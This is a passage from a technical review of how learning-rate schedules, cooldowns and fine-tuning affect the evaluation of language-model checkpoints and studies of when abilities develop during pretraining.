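This also helps with one of the study's limits, which is that the team fine-tuned each checkpoint only once. A single fine-tuning run can be quite noisy. Duan compared 18 post-training runs, most of them reinforcement learning, on two base models, and only 28 to 36% of the variation in one run's gains from problem to problem was common to independent runs. Benchmark averages are steadier, but Cai and colleagues still warn against reading much into small differences between neighbours. The overall trend is safer. Eight scores in random order would follow the order of training this closely only about once in a thousand tries. (That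 is a little generous, since the team picked out these stretches for showing the pattern.)

A more serious problem is that the two averages come from different benchmark suites. Of the 22 base benchmarks, only two test mathematics, and seven test common sense and everyday facts, including HellaSwag and PIQA, which barely respond to a cooldown either. Of the 13 benchmarks used after fine-tuning, four test mathematics and four test programming. If the model was mainly getting better at mathematics and code between 4 and 7 trillion tokens, the fine-tuned average would have risen faster than the base average even without any format problem. Comparing only the six benchmarks in both suites, which include MMLU and GSM8K, would help to settle the matter, but the study gives only the averages for its checkpoints.

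Base scores rank models much more reliably when the models are far apart. Cai and colleagues gave six base models of similar size the same fine-tuning, and the order of their average scores didn't change. *Before They Can Solve* (2026) reports a similar result for programming. Three base models, each fine-tuned on the same 16.8 billion tokens, scored 28.5, 53.1 and 61.2 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing faults in real software. Three measurements that took less compute, including how well each model predicted the decisive actions in recorded solutions, had given the same order before fine-tuning. Neighbouring checkpoints of one run are much harder to rank because they may differ by less than a point. The choice of benchmark also matters. In *The Magic Correlations*, Fan, Paparas and colleagues (2026) examined which rankings from pretraining survive fine-tuning and found that reliability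 varied dramatically.

### Could the learning rate explain the flat scores?

The learning rate in the 801 run reached 0.0005 after 2,000 steps, stayed there for 11.5 trillion tokens, and then fell to a tenth of that in the last 0.2 trillion. All 23 checkpoints were therefore raw, and every base score probably includes a cooldown gap.

But a constant gap lowers a curve without flattening it. The learning rate could explain the plateaus only if the gap had widened about as fast as the model improved, and there is little evidence that gaps do this. In Yano and colleagues' experiments, the gap in loss was smaller in the 2-trillion-token run than in the shorter one, and scores on the LLM-jp-4 trunk kept rising at a constant rate.

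The end of the first plateau is also hard to explain this way. Between 7 and 7.5 trillion tokens, the base score rose 3.3 points, from 60.76 to 64.05, while the learning rate was still at its peak. So the high rate can't have been capping the base score. At 7 trillion tokens, the team had cut the share of web text from 48% to 23%, added more papers, books and question-and-answer text, and changed a setting for how the model represents word positions. The model may have learned the format of the tests from the new question-and-answer text, but it seems to have gained more than that, because its fine-tuned score rose 2.8 points with half as much fine-tuning.

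Cai and colleagues suggest another possible cause. Each layer of the model has many small subnetworks, called experts, and sends each token to only a few of them. Between about 2.2 and 6 trillion training tokens, layer 15 came to distribute tokens very unevenly among its experts, while the base scores rose more and more slowly. The uneven distribution could have slowed the model's learning, but it can't have stopped it, given the later rise in fine-tuned scores.

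The learning rate still can't be ruled out, because fine-tuning may act as a partial cooldown. Developers usually fine-tune at a low rate that falls towards zero, as Yano and colleagues did, and this would let the weights settle towards the valley floor. Cai and colleagues don't report the rate they used. If the gap did widen during the plateaus, fine-tuning could have closed part of it and revealed progress that the gap had hidden.

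One could test this directly by cooling the learning rate on two branches, one ending at 4.1 trillion tokens and the other at 7 trillion, using the original data, and running the 22 base benchmarks on both. A clear rise from the first branch to the second would suggest that the learning rate had kept the raw scores flat. If the cooled scores were just as flat, the format or the choice of benchmarks would be a more likely cause. Two cooldowns of 0.1 trillion tokens each would have added less than 2% to the run.

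Fine-tuning a raw checkpoint also doesn't predict how good the finished model will be. After training on the same fine-tuning set, the finished 801 model averaged 81.34 on its 13 benchmarks, 8.4 points above the last of the 23 checkpoints. During the final 0.3 trillion tokens of pretraining, the learning rate was lower and the data newly included much longer passages, records of software agents at work and instruction data, so the cooldown may account for only a small part of the difference.

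### Does a cooldown help after fine-tuning?

A cooldown before fine-tuning might be unnecessary, since fine-tuning may remove some of the cooldown gap. Yano and colleagues found that such a cooldown can even be harmful. They fine-tuned their models on the Tulu 3 instruction set, tried learning rates from 0.0000005 to 0.001 for each model, and kept the rate that did best on AlpacaEval, in which another language model judges the answers. The table adds results after fine-tuning to their six earlier comparisons of a constant rate with a cooldown to zero. A positive number means the model with the cooldown scored higher.

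| Model and pretraining data | Effect of the cooldown before fine-tuning | Effect of the cooldown after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion weights, old data throughout | +0.5 | −1.3 |
| 8 billion weights, old data throughout | +0.8 | −1.4 |
| 1 billion weights, 2 trillion tokens, old data throughout | +1.5 | −1.0 |
| 1 billion weights, new data at the end | +0.1 | −0.8 |
| 8 billion weights, new data at the end | +2.1 | −2.5 |
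| 1 billion weights, 2.5 trillion tokens, new data at the end | −1.3 | −1.9 |

The cooldown lowered the fine-tuned score in all six cases, although in five of them it had raised the score before fine-tuning. The constant-rate models also scored 0.3 to 1.4 points higher than the best model from any decaying schedule.

That consistency is the best argument for a real effect, because each difference is small enough to be noise. The benchmarks also change between the two columns, and the averages hide some large differences. A cooldown doesn't make a model worse on every benchmark after fine-tuning. In the fifth row, the cooled model's whole deficit comes from GSM8K, where it scored 34.5 after fine-tuning and the constant-rate model scored 54.7. The cooled model averaged half a point higher on the other six tests. In the first two rows, the cooled models were still ahead on MMLU after fine-tuning,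 by 0.8 and 1.0 points.

Yano and colleagues explain the reversal by the shape of the loss surface. If fine-tuning moves the weights by a step $\delta$ from a low point where the surface has curvature $H$, the pretraining loss rises by about

$$\tfrac12\,\delta^{\top}H\,\delta$$

For steps of length $s$ in random directions among $d$ weights, this averages

$$\frac{s^2\,\mathrm{Tr}(H)}{2d}$$

where the trace $\mathrm{Tr}(H)$ is the sum of the curvatures in all directions. In the models with 1 billion weights, the trace was two to three times as high after a decaying schedule as after a constant one. The same amount of movement would then undo two to three times as much of the earlier learning.

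The cooled model's math results fit this account. Its GSM8K score fell from 53.9 before fine-tuning to 34.5 after, while the constant-rate model's score rose from 52.8 to 54.7. The test after fine-tuning gave both models fewer worked examples. But fine-tuning doesn't move weights in random directions, and the direct evidence is limited. Yano and colleagues found a correlation of −0.71 between the trace and the fine-tuned score, across only seven models.

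### Weight size and the fine-tuning rate

Marin's *Experiment 950* seems to suggest the opposite. Marin, an open project that trains language models, had an 8-billion-parameter model that did well on ordinary evaluations but followed instructions badly after fine-tuning. The same fine-tuning recipe had worked on OLMo and Llama 3, which used cosine schedules, whereas Marin had used WSD and its variant WSD-S.

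To investigate, the project trained three models of 1.4 billion weights on 1 trillion tokens each. One had a WSD schedule and a peak rate of 0.001, and the other two had cosine schedules with peaks of 0.001 and 0.0003. Their final losses were very similar. Marin then fine-tuned each model four times:

| Pretraining schedule | Average AlpacaEval score | Standard deviation over four runs |
|---|---|---|
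| WSD, peak 0.001 | 0.57 | 0.21 |
| Cosine, peak 0.001 | 0.88 | 0.27 |
| Cosine, peak 0.0003 | 1.10 | 0.21 |

The WSD model did worst. It scored about 3.5 standard errors below the low-rate cosine model, but only about 1.8 below the cosine model with the same peak learning rate. If the scores are percentages of comparisons won, as is usual for AlpacaEval, each model won only about one comparison in a hundred, so the test may have been too hard to separate them well.

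The experiment compares different decaying schedules and has no constant-rate model, so it doesn't show that a cooldown does harm. If anything, it suggests that a long time at a high rate does. Marin attributes the problem to the size of the weights, which were largest in the WSD model. Many layers in these networks give the same output if all their weights are multiplied by some number $c$, so the larger weights make no difference to the pretraining loss. But changing such a layer's behaviour by a given amount then takes steps $c$ times as large. AdamW's step size depends mainly on the learning rate, so the fine-tuning rate has to be about $c$ times as high. On the original 8-billion-weight model, a much higher fine-tuning rate fixed many of the problems.

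The choice of fine-tuning rate may reconcile the two studies. Yano and colleagues chose a fine-tuning rate for each model, and the models they pretrained at a constant rate on the old data throughout needed higher fine-tuning rates than most of the cooled ones. For the 1-billion-weight models in the first row of their results, the best fine-tuning rate was 0.0003 after constant-rate pretraining and 0.0001 after every decaying schedule. If they had used 0.0001 for all of these models, the constant-rate model might have lost its small lead.

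A team that fine-tunes checkpoints to monitor a run should therefore check whether one fine-tuning learning rate suits them all. If the weights keep growing during pretraining, a fixed rate changes later checkpoints less, so their scores could understate their progress. Trying three rates on each checkpoint triples the training needed, but 6 billion tokens a time is still modest. The team should choose the rate using questions that don't count towards the reported score. Yano and colleagues chose theirs using AlpacaEval, which was also part of the reported average.

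### After the first fine-tuning

Supervised fine-tuning is usually the first stage of turning a base model into a product. Later stages often include reinforcement learning and preference training, which teaches a model to favour answers that people or other models prefer. Checkpoints that score the same after supervised fine-tuning can score very differently after these stages.

Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Similar Models Learn Differently*, trained six branches from one partly trained checkpoint. The branches differed only in their last 500 million tokens of pretraining, equal to at most 1% of the earlier pretraining. After identical fine-tuning, they scored within about a point of one another on instruction following, refusals and general ability. But they ended up very different after the same further training, with both preference training and reinforcement learning. This matters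 for cooled branches too, because teams often choose special data for the last part of pretraining.

A higher score after fine-tuning can be a sign that the model will do worse after reinforcement learning. In *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR*, Aphale and Liu fine-tuned two programming models for 1.0 to 5.8 epochs and then applied reinforcement learning. With Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, the share of problems solved within ten attempts after reinforcement learning fell from 0.806 to 0.481 as the fine-tuning got longer. The models that scored higher before reinforcement learning tended to score lower after it.

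The method they used makes $g$ attempts at each problem and reinforces those that do better than the group. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$ and earns either 1 or 0, the average variance of the rewards within a group is

$$p\,(1-p)\,\frac{g-1}{g}$$

With eight attempts, this is 0.22 at $p = 0.5$ but less than 0.01 at $p = 0.01$. At $p = 0.01$, all eight attempts fail 92% of the time, which leaves nothing to reinforce. Long fine-tuning can make a model's answers so uniform that it almost never solves some problems, even by luck. Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025) likewise warn in *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* that high scores after supervised fine-tuning can be a misleading guide to the results of reinforcement learning.

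The amount of fine-tuning can change a ranking as well. To measure how quickly a model learns from fine-tuning, Cai and colleagues fit the score after $N$ steps with

$$s(N) = b + k\,\log_{10}\frac{N}{N_0}$$

where $N_0$ is the first point tested, $b$ is the score there and $k$ is the gain for every tenfold increase in fine-tuning. On BFCL, a test of using software tools, the finished 801 model scored 31.3 after 55 steps and Qwen3-30B-A3B scored 40.0. But $k$ was 8.6 for the 801 model and only 3.3 for Qwen3. The 801 model led from step 697 on, and by step 3,485 it was ahead by 48.7 to 46.3. A shorter test would have picked the other model. Cai and colleagues have compared only different models in this way, and applying the method to checkpoints of one run would mean testing each at several points during fine-tuning.

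Fine-tuned scores can also flatten while a base model is still improving. *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (2025) reports experiments that fine-tuned intermediate checkpoints on conversations, using five random seeds. The loss on similar conversations kept falling with longer pretraining, but chat models made from late checkpoints were about as good as the one made from the final checkpoint, winning nearly half of their comparisons with it. A fine-tuned score can therefore fail to reflect progress if the test is too easy or measures the wrong skill.

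### Four ways to test a checkpoint

| Checkpoint tested | Extra training | What the score measures | Main sources of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | None | The model as it is now, at the full learning rate | The cooldown gap and unfamiliar test formats |
| Averaged | None, but the team must keep several checkpoints | Roughly what earlier training would give once most of the bouncing is gone | A badly chosen window and unfamiliar formats |
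| Cooled | 0.21 trillion tokens per branch in the LLM-jp-4 run | How good a base model the run would produce if it ended now | Cooldown length, new data and unfamiliar formats |
| Fine-tuned | 6.3 billion tokens (one epoch) or 12.7 billion (two epochs) per checkpoint in the 801 run | What the model can do after a small amount of further training | The fine-tuning data and rate, and new learning during fine-tuning |

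At these sizes, one cooled branch takes as much training as fine-tuning about 33 checkpoints for one epoch, or about 17 for two. A team could therefore fine-tune often and run cooldowns only where the fine-tuned and raw scores disagree. The fine-tuned score is also more relevant in a dangerous-capability test, where the concern is what someone could get the model to do with a little extra work.

A team can combine the methods, for example by fine-tuning a cooled checkpoint, which corrects for both the learning rate and the format. But in experiments by Yano and colleagues, models trained with a cooldown scored lower after fine-tuning than models trained without one. A team that wants to know how well a checkpoint can perform after fine-tuning should therefore fine-tune the raw version as well, and choose a suitable learning rate for each.

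## Studies of how abilities develop during training

Developers test checkpoints to steer a run, while other researchers use them to study how models learn. These researchers compare checkpoints from one run to find when an ability or an internal structure first appears. They might set a threshold for an ability, such as 10 points above guessing, and note how many tokens the model had trained on when its score first passed it. To find when an internal structure appears, they look inside each checkpoint for something like an induction head, a component that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies what followed it.

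*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of models, describes two aims for studying how models change during training. One is to explain how mechanisms form, change or disappear. The other is to use these changes to learn about the model itself, for example to decide between two explanations of a behaviour or to predict a later failure. Both often depend on when a mechanism or behaviour appeared, and the learning rate can shift that timing.

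### How the learning rate shifts an onset

At a constant learning rate, an ability passes its threshold later in raw checkpoints than it would in cooled-down ones. This delay, the reading lag, equals the cooldown gap divided by the rate at which the raw score rises, so it is short for abilities that appear suddenly.

When a skill improves slowly, its onset can appear much later in raw checkpoints than it would with a cooldown. The order of onsets can also change, because the gap between scores with and without a cooldown differs between skills. Suppose that with a cooldown a model would reach the threshold in arithmetic at 100 billion tokens and in common sense at 120 billion, and that both raw scores rise by 0.1 points per billion tokens. If the gap is 6 points in arithmetic and 1 point in common sense, the raw scores reach the threshold at 160 and 130 billion tokens, so common sense wrongly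 appears to develop first.

The delayed gains appear together when the learning rate is lowered at the end of the run. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior*, Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues (2026) trained a model of 3 billion weights on 100 billion tokens of the Marin project's data mixture. The learning rate stayed at its peak until about 90 billion tokens, then fell to a tenth of that. These are the scores of their ordinary model. In LAMBADA, the model has to supply the last word of a passage.

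| Tokens | Learning rate | LAMBADA | HellaSwag | Average of four kinds of task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 42 billion | Peak | 55.7 | 56.7 | 59.7 |
| 63 billion | Peak | 58.6 | 60.0 | 60.8 |
| 84 billion | Peak | 58.7 | 60.8 | 62.0 |
| 100 billion | A tenth of the peak | 63.3 | 64.9 | 64.7 |

LAMBADA rose by 0.1 points between 63 and 84 billion tokens and by 4.6 points over the next 16 billion, on the same data mixture. Dating the ability by a score of 60 would place it in those last 16 billion tokens, but that date would mostly reflect when the team chose to start the learning-rate decay. HellaSwag rose by 4.1 points over the same period, more than in the comparisons of earlier sections, so even a benchmark that usually responds little to a cooldown can sometimes give a misleading date.

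A cosine schedule spreads the same gain over the whole run. If the gap shrinks in proportion to the learning rate $\eta$, as the hill part of the loss does in theory, then

$$\frac{dS_{\text{raw}}}{dt} = \frac{dS_{\text{cooled}}}{dt} + \frac{g}{\eta_{\max}}\left(-\frac{d\eta}{dt}\right)$$

where $g$ is the gap in points at the peak rate. The last term adds most to the slope in the middle of the run, where the cosine curve falls fastest. Take a model whose cooled score would rise by 1 point in every quarter of training, with a gap of 3 points at the peak and a final rate of a tenth. Its checkpoints would show gains of about 1.4 points in the first quarter, 2 in each of the next two, and 1.4 in the last. The record has a speed-up and a slowdown even though the model learned at a steady pace.

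Some conclusions hold despite this bias. *Keyword Harnesses Fail Open* (2026) studies tool use in a model of 600 million weights whose training ended at step 154,000 of a planned 240,000, partway down a cosine schedule. The paper treats the model as a conservative lower bound on what its training recipe could produce. That is reasonable because the paper claims that the model has the ability. The same reasoning would not support a claim that an ability is still missing at some checkpoint.

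### The schedules of the public suites

Most of these studies rely on a few open projects that publish checkpoints from throughout a run. The most widely used is Pythia, a family of models that the research group EleutherAI trained on about 300 billion tokens each, with a cosine schedule that ends at a tenth of the peak learning rate. Each model has 154 checkpoints, including a dense series from the first steps. The 7-billion-weight OLMo 2 model also used a cosine schedule, which was planned for 5 trillion tokens but stopped at about 4 trillion, before a second stage of training on better data. SmolLM3 and LLM-jp-4 used WSD schedules.

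Some research teams train their own smaller suites of models. *Training Dynamics Underlying Language Model Scaling Laws* (2025) describes models trained for 262,144 steps, with checkpoints at every power of two. The learning rate stayed constant after a warmup of 2,000 steps.

| Run | Schedule | Learning rate at the saved points |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia | Cosine | 99% of the peak at step 10,000, 55% at step 72,000, 10% at step 143,000 |
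| OLMo 2, 7 billion weights, first stage | Cosine, cut short | 91% of the peak at 1 trillion tokens, 55% at 2.5 trillion, about 20% at the end |
| SmolLM3 | WSD | The peak until roughly the last tenth of the run |
| LLM-jp-4, 8.6 billion weights, first phase (Liu and colleagues) | WSD | 0.0003 on the trunk, zero at the end of each of three branches |
| 3-billion-weight models of Yamaguchi and colleagues | WSD | 0.0005 until the last tenth of the run, then down to 0.00005 |
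| Models of *Training Dynamics Underlying Language Model Scaling Laws* | Constant after warmup | The peak at every checkpoint from step 2,048 on |

The percentages for Pythia and OLMo 2 follow from the cosine formula.

These differences matter most when a study compares suites. At 300 billion tokens, a Pythia model's learning rate has finished decaying, while an OLMo 2 model's is still within 1% of its peak. If the Pythia model shows an ability at that point that the OLMo 2 model lacks, the learning-rate schedule may be a reason, as may the data and model size.

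Learning-rate warmup also biases results from the start of a run. Pythia's warmup lasted 1,430 steps, or about 3 billion tokens, so any ability that appears in the first few billion tokens does so while the learning rate is rising or has just stopped rising. *Measuring Structured Predictability in Neural Training Dynamics* (2026) avoids this by starting its analysis late enough that the earliest checkpoint it uses, at step 2,000, comes after the warmup.

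LLM-jp-4 comes closest to what a developmental study needs, because its three cooled branches share a warmup and a trunk. Three points in training are too few to follow an ability closely, but they can show whether the trunk's scores track it accurately.

### Checkpoints of a long run against finished short runs

Qi, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *EvoLM*, measured how far mid-run checkpoints fall short of finished models. They trained a model of 1 billion weights on 160 billion tokens and saved checkpoints at 20 and 40 billion. They also trained two separate models that finished at 20 and 40 billion tokens, each with its own complete cosine schedule. They first tested all four on the base benchmarks, six tests of common sense and science that include HellaSwag and PIQA. They then gave each the same fine-tuning on 100,000 mathematical examples and tested it on the two easiest levels of MATH,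 a set of competition problems.

| Model | Six base benchmarks | MATH level 1, one attempt | Level 1, best of 16 attempts | Level 2, one attempt | Level 2, best of 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finished at 20 billion | 46.43 | 2.75 | 17.85 | 3.36 | 15.10 |
| Checkpoint at 20 billion | 46.07 | 2.52 | 11.44 | 1.90 | 12.64 |
| Finished at 40 billion | 49.38 | 2.97 | 17.96 | 3.36 | 14.88 |
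| Checkpoint at 40 billion | 49.06 | 1.37 | 9.38 | 2.68 | 8.72 |

The raw checkpoints scored lower than their cooled-down versions in every comparison. On the base benchmarks, the gap was about a third of a point. Scores were rising by about 3 points with each doubling of the training tokens, so the raw scores lagged by less than a tenth of the training so far, which is small enough for a study of common sense.

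On mathematics, judged by the best of 16 attempts, the finished models were equally good at 20 and 40 billion tokens. Between the same two points, the checkpoints from the long run fell from 11.4 to 9.4 on level 1 and from 12.6 to 8.7 on level 2. Someone with only the long run might have reported that the model was losing mathematical ability, and perhaps looked for a mechanism to explain it.

The single-attempt scores are too low to support much of a conclusion. Level 1 has 437 problems, so 1.37% is six of them. The best-of-16 differences at 40 billion tokens are stronger evidence, at about four standard errors on each level. But those standard errors account only for the choice of problems, not for random variation between training and fine-tuning runs.

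Qi and colleagues warn against using mid-run checkpoints as stand-ins for fully trained smaller models and recommend comparing only runs that each have a complete schedule. They attribute the checkpoint's shortfall to learning-rate decay and data repetition that the shorter runs complete and the checkpoint doesn't. If they are right, the learning rate isn't the only difference between the checkpoint and the shorter runs. It is unclear what data the shorter runs repeated, since the listed settings give a single pass through the data and the corpus has about 1.3 trillion tokens.

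Two other differences probably matter too. The settings put the warmup at a tenth of each run, which is 2 billion tokens for the shortest run and 16 billion for the longest, so the longest run's checkpoint at 20 billion tokens had spent four fifths of its training in warmup. The slow start can't explain the result at 40 billion, though. By then the long run's sum of learning rates was nearly 50% larger than the finished model's, and in the river-valley picture it should have been further downstream.

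The other difference is in the fine-tuning learning rate. Yano and colleagues found the opposite, that models without a cooldown did better after fine-tuning, but they chose a rate for each model, and the constant-rate models often needed a higher one. Qi and colleagues used 0.00001 for all of their 1-billion-weight models, a tenth or less of the rates that worked best for Yano and colleagues' models of that size. The fine-tuning data and batches differed, so the rates aren't directly comparable, but a rate too low for all the models could hurt the raw checkpoints most. Part of the gap in mathematics may therefore come from the fine-tuning, and the gap of a third of a point on the base benchmarks is a cleaner measure of the effect of the missing decay.

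### Grammar scores that change sign

Many developmental studies compare two training recipes by testing checkpoints of both. If the two runs have the same schedule and the same cooldown gap, the gap cancels out when one run's score is subtracted from the other's. Yamaguchi and colleagues provide enough data to check how well this comparison works.

Yamaguchi and colleagues studied pre-pretraining, in which a model trains briefly on artificial sequences before it trains on ordinary text. Their main version used 500 steps on an artificial language of interleaved brackets. Earlier researchers had reported that this gives a model a head start in grammar. The team compared models with and without pre-pretraining at three sizes and on four data mixtures, for 12 pairs in total. Each model trained for 10,000 steps, or 21 billion tokens, and was tested every 1,000 steps. The learning rate fell only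 during the last 1,000 steps, so only the checkpoint at step 10,000 had gone through a cooldown.

The team tested grammar with BLiMP, which presents two nearly identical sentences and checks whether the model gives the grammatical one a higher probability. They compared the effect of pre-pretraining at the final checkpoint with its average effect over several checkpoints. On BLiMP, the two had opposite signs in five or six of the 12 pairs, depending on which checkpoints were averaged. In the smallest model on the SmolLM3 mixture, pre-pretraining appeared to raise the score by 2.9 points at step 10,000 but to lower it by 0.3 points on average over the second half of the run. On the average of ten general benchmarks, the signs differed only when the team left out the cooled checkpoint, and then in two pairs.

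If the cooldown gap were larger for one recipe than the other, the difference between them on BLiMP should move in the same direction in most pairs when the models are cooled. The difference was larger at the cooled checkpoint than on average in seven pairs and smaller in five, about what one would expect from checkpoint noise. Repeating one configuration with three random seeds gave differences of −0.3, +0.1 and +0.9.

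On the general benchmarks, by contrast, 10 of the 12 pairs showed a larger advantage for pre-pretraining at the cooled checkpoint than in the average of the five raw checkpoints before it. Across all pairs, the advantage was about 1.6 points after cooling and 1.1 points before. It had grown little earlier in training, so the cooldown is a plausible cause of the increase. If so, the effect of cooling didn't fully cancel when the models in a pair were compared, and the raw checkpoints understated the benefit by about a third, though they still showed that pre-pretraining helps.

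A learning-rate cooldown doesn't remove the noise in BLiMP scores. In a longer run on 100 billion tokens of web text, the pre-pretrained model scored 79.5 at 84 billion tokens and 64.4 at the end, after its cooldown, even though its average on general benchmarks rose. The ordinary model stayed at about 80. Yamaguchi and colleagues found that most of the instability comes from the questions about meaning. The effect of pre-pretraining on those questions had an average standard deviation of 5.7 points between checkpoints, compared with 0.9 for the syntax questions. A study of how syntax develops should therefore report the syntax questions separately from the overall score.

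They reject the idea of a head start in grammar partly because few of the BLiMP gains were stable. They call a gain stable if its average exceeds its standard deviation across checkpoints. Only one of the 12 BLiMP effects met this criterion, compared with 10 of 12 on the general benchmarks. They also repeated the analysis without the cooled checkpoint, so the conclusion is unlikely to be due to noise or the learning-rate schedule.

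Their estimate of how much training was saved is more sensitive to the use of raw checkpoints. On the Marin mixture, the pre-pretrained model averaged 62.3 at 63 billion tokens, and the ordinary one needed 84 billion to reach 62.0, so they conclude that pre-pretraining saved at least 21 billion tokens. Both scores come from raw checkpoints, so the comparison is fair in that respect. But the estimated saving depends on how fast the scores were rising, and scores can rise more slowly across raw checkpoints than across cooled ones. Cooled branches ending at 63 and 84 billion tokens would give a more reliable estimate.

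### How exposed other findings are

Raw checkpoints are fairly reliable for judging the order in which skills appear. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) tracks when skills appear in nine models from the OLMo-2, OLMo-3, LLM360 and Pythia suites, using about 20 checkpoints per model from at most the first trillion training tokens. Over that range, the learning rate of the 7-billion-weight OLMo-2 model never drops below about 91% of its peak, while the Pythia models go through their whole learning-rate decline. If two skills appear in the same order in both, the learning rate is unlikely to be the reason. *Logic Before Language* (2026) summarizes related studies as finding that skills develop in broadly consistent ways across random seeds, model families and data mixtures. A gap of a few points between raw and cooled-down scores could still reverse the order of two skills that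 appear close together, and it could change the estimate of when each skill appears.

Skills that appear late in training are harder to interpret. *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics* (2026) tracks benchmark scores through the two training stages of OLMo-2 7B. HellaSwag and OpenBookQA scores rose quickly early in the first stage and showed no appreciable gain in the second. GSM8K scores improved quickly in the second stage, which lasted 50 billion tokens. That stage also introduced new data and its own learning-rate decay, so the late gain doesn't show that mathematics develops last. The paper's experiments on this stage lasted only 1 billion tokens at a constant learning rate, and used GSM8K because its score changes so quickly. New data may therefore account for much of the gain without any cooldown.

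Studies that track features inside the model don't depend on benchmark scores. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) uses a crosscoder, a small network that describes the activations of several checkpoints with one shared list of features. Each checkpoint has its own decoder, which turns the features back into that checkpoint's activations. If $d_i^{(c)}$ is the vector that the decoder of checkpoint $c$ uses for feature $i$, a simple measure of how far the feature belongs to that checkpoint is

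$$r_i^{(c)} = \frac{\lVert d_i^{(c)}\rVert}{\sum_{c'}\lVert d_i^{(c')}\rVert}$$

A feature with a share near zero in the early checkpoints and a large one later has appeared in between.

*Learning to Read Out* (2026) applies crosscoders to 32 checkpoints from each of several Pythia models and from OLMo-2 7B. Of the Pythia checkpoints, 20 come before step 10,000, when the learning rate is still rising or within 1% of its peak. The next four are at 98 to 89% of the peak, and the last eight go from 79% down to 10%. The cosine decay can't have caused a feature that appears before step 10,000, though the warmup could have affected it. If a feature strengthens over the last eight checkpoints, the cause could be more training or the lower learning rate, which reduces noise in the weights.

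The size of that second effect is not yet known. Training a crosscoder on a raw checkpoint and the cooled checkpoint made from it would help measure it. If the crosscoder found many features only in the cooled checkpoint, researchers would need to re-examine apparent late development in cosine suites.

The shape of a model's internal representations gives another kind of date. RankMe, a common measure, estimates how many independent directions the activations fill. With $\sigma_k$ for the singular values of the matrix of activations, which measure its extent in each direction,

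$$\text{RankMe} = \exp\Big(-\sum_k p_k \ln p_k\Big), \qquad p_k = \frac{\sigma_k}{\sum_j \sigma_j}$$

*The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers* (2026) tracked RankMe in models of 405,000 to 151 million weights. It tested three hard tasks at each of six model sizes, and in all 18 cases RankMe fell to a minimum before the model learned the task. Using more widely spaced checkpoints could move the minimum by a few hundred steps, but it still came first.

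That check doesn't cover the learning rate, which could bias the order. The reading lag delays the date of the ability but not necessarily that of the minimum, so an ability that a cooled model would already have at the minimum could seem to come afterwards. This matters only if the interval between the two events is shorter than the lag, which is unlikely for a task that a model acquires suddenly. A branch cooled to end at the minimum would settle the order. If the ability really comes later, the cooled model shouldn't be able to do the task yet.

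*Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* also uses RankMe. According to *Logic Before Language*, that study divides pretraining into warm-up, entropy-seeking and compression-seeking phases. In a run with a cosine schedule, a late phase occurs while the learning rate is falling. The phase could then equally well reflect the model beginning to organize what it has learned or the noise in its weights fading. A run at a constant learning rate could distinguish these explanations, because the phase would still appear only under the first.

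Measures of curvature are the most vulnerable to learning-rate effects, because the learning rate helps determine the curvature itself. In the two-weight valley, each step multiplies the distance from the river by $1-\eta\gamma$, so training becomes unstable when the steepness $\gamma$ exceeds $2/\eta$. *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?* (2026) estimated the highest stable learning rate at more than 3,000 checkpoints of models with 43 to 787 million weights. At many of them, it was close to the rate in use. If the learning rate falls to a tenth of its peak, the limit on steepness rises tenfold, so curvature can grow by that much without the model gaining any new ability. Some researchers mark stages of development with the local learning coefficient, which measures how quickly the region of low loss around the weights narrows. This differs from curvature but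 also depends on the shape of the loss near the current weights, so a stage boundary that coincides with a change in the learning rate may be an effect of that change.

### Using loss as the clock

Some studies record the loss at which an ability appears, instead of the token count, hoping to find a threshold that holds for models of every size. *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* (2025) did this for models that learn to recall and continue number sequences. Larger models acquired the abilities after fewer examples, but most sizes acquired them at similar losses.

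This doesn't remove the effect of the learning rate. If the ability depends mainly on the river part of the loss, a constant-rate run acquires it at a higher loss than a finished run does. Consistent with this, Yano and colleagues' constant-rate models scored better than their loss would suggest. A loss threshold found on one schedule may therefore not hold on another.

The loss curve can itself be the object of study. *Training Dynamics Underlying Language Model Scaling Laws* examines loss deceleration, a marked slowdown in improvement, and tests whether it arises because progress on some examples undoes progress on others. None of the runs had a cooldown, so all of the evidence comes from raw checkpoints. The raw loss $L$ includes a hill part, and researchers usually measure such a slowdown by the slope on logarithmic axes:

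$$\frac{d\ln L}{d\ln t} = \frac{t}{L}\,\frac{dL}{dt}$$

A constant hill part of 0.1 on a loss of 3 raises $L$ by about 3% and leaves $dL/dt$ unchanged, so it flattens the slope of $\log L$ by only about 3%, far too little to cause a marked slowdown. A hill part that was still growing could contribute more. Cooling one branch before the bend and two after it would show whether the river part also slows down.

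### Checks for a doubtful case

Averaging checkpoints is the easiest check because it needs no training. The researcher repeats the analysis on averages of neighbouring checkpoints and sees whether the onset moves. Checkpoints in the later part of a Pythia run are 1,000 steps apart, so averaging four of them covers about 6 billion tokens. This would blur a shorter onset and may mix in weights from before the ability existed. Averaging helps least near the end of a cosine run, where little bouncing remains. It isn't practical with checkpoints saved at powers of two, because the last two are half the run apart.

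Cooling down a few branches around the onset shows more clearly when an ability developed. Suppose an ability appears on the trunk at 50 billion tokens. The researcher could run three 10% cooldowns on the same data as the trunk, ending at 40, 50 and 60 billion tokens. If the branch that ends at 40 billion already has the ability, the recorded date was too late. If only the later branches have it, the recorded date was about right. Together, the three cooldowns use 15 billion tokens. Outside researchers can often do this with the published weights alone, since Dremov and colleagues found that resetting the optimizer at the start of a cooldown did little harm.

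Branches also take less training than separate finished runs. Qi and colleagues trained five separate models with 1 billion weights, on 20 to 320 billion tokens each, for a total of 620 billion tokens. One trunk with cooldowns ending at the same five token counts, each covering the last 10% of its count, would take 350 billion.

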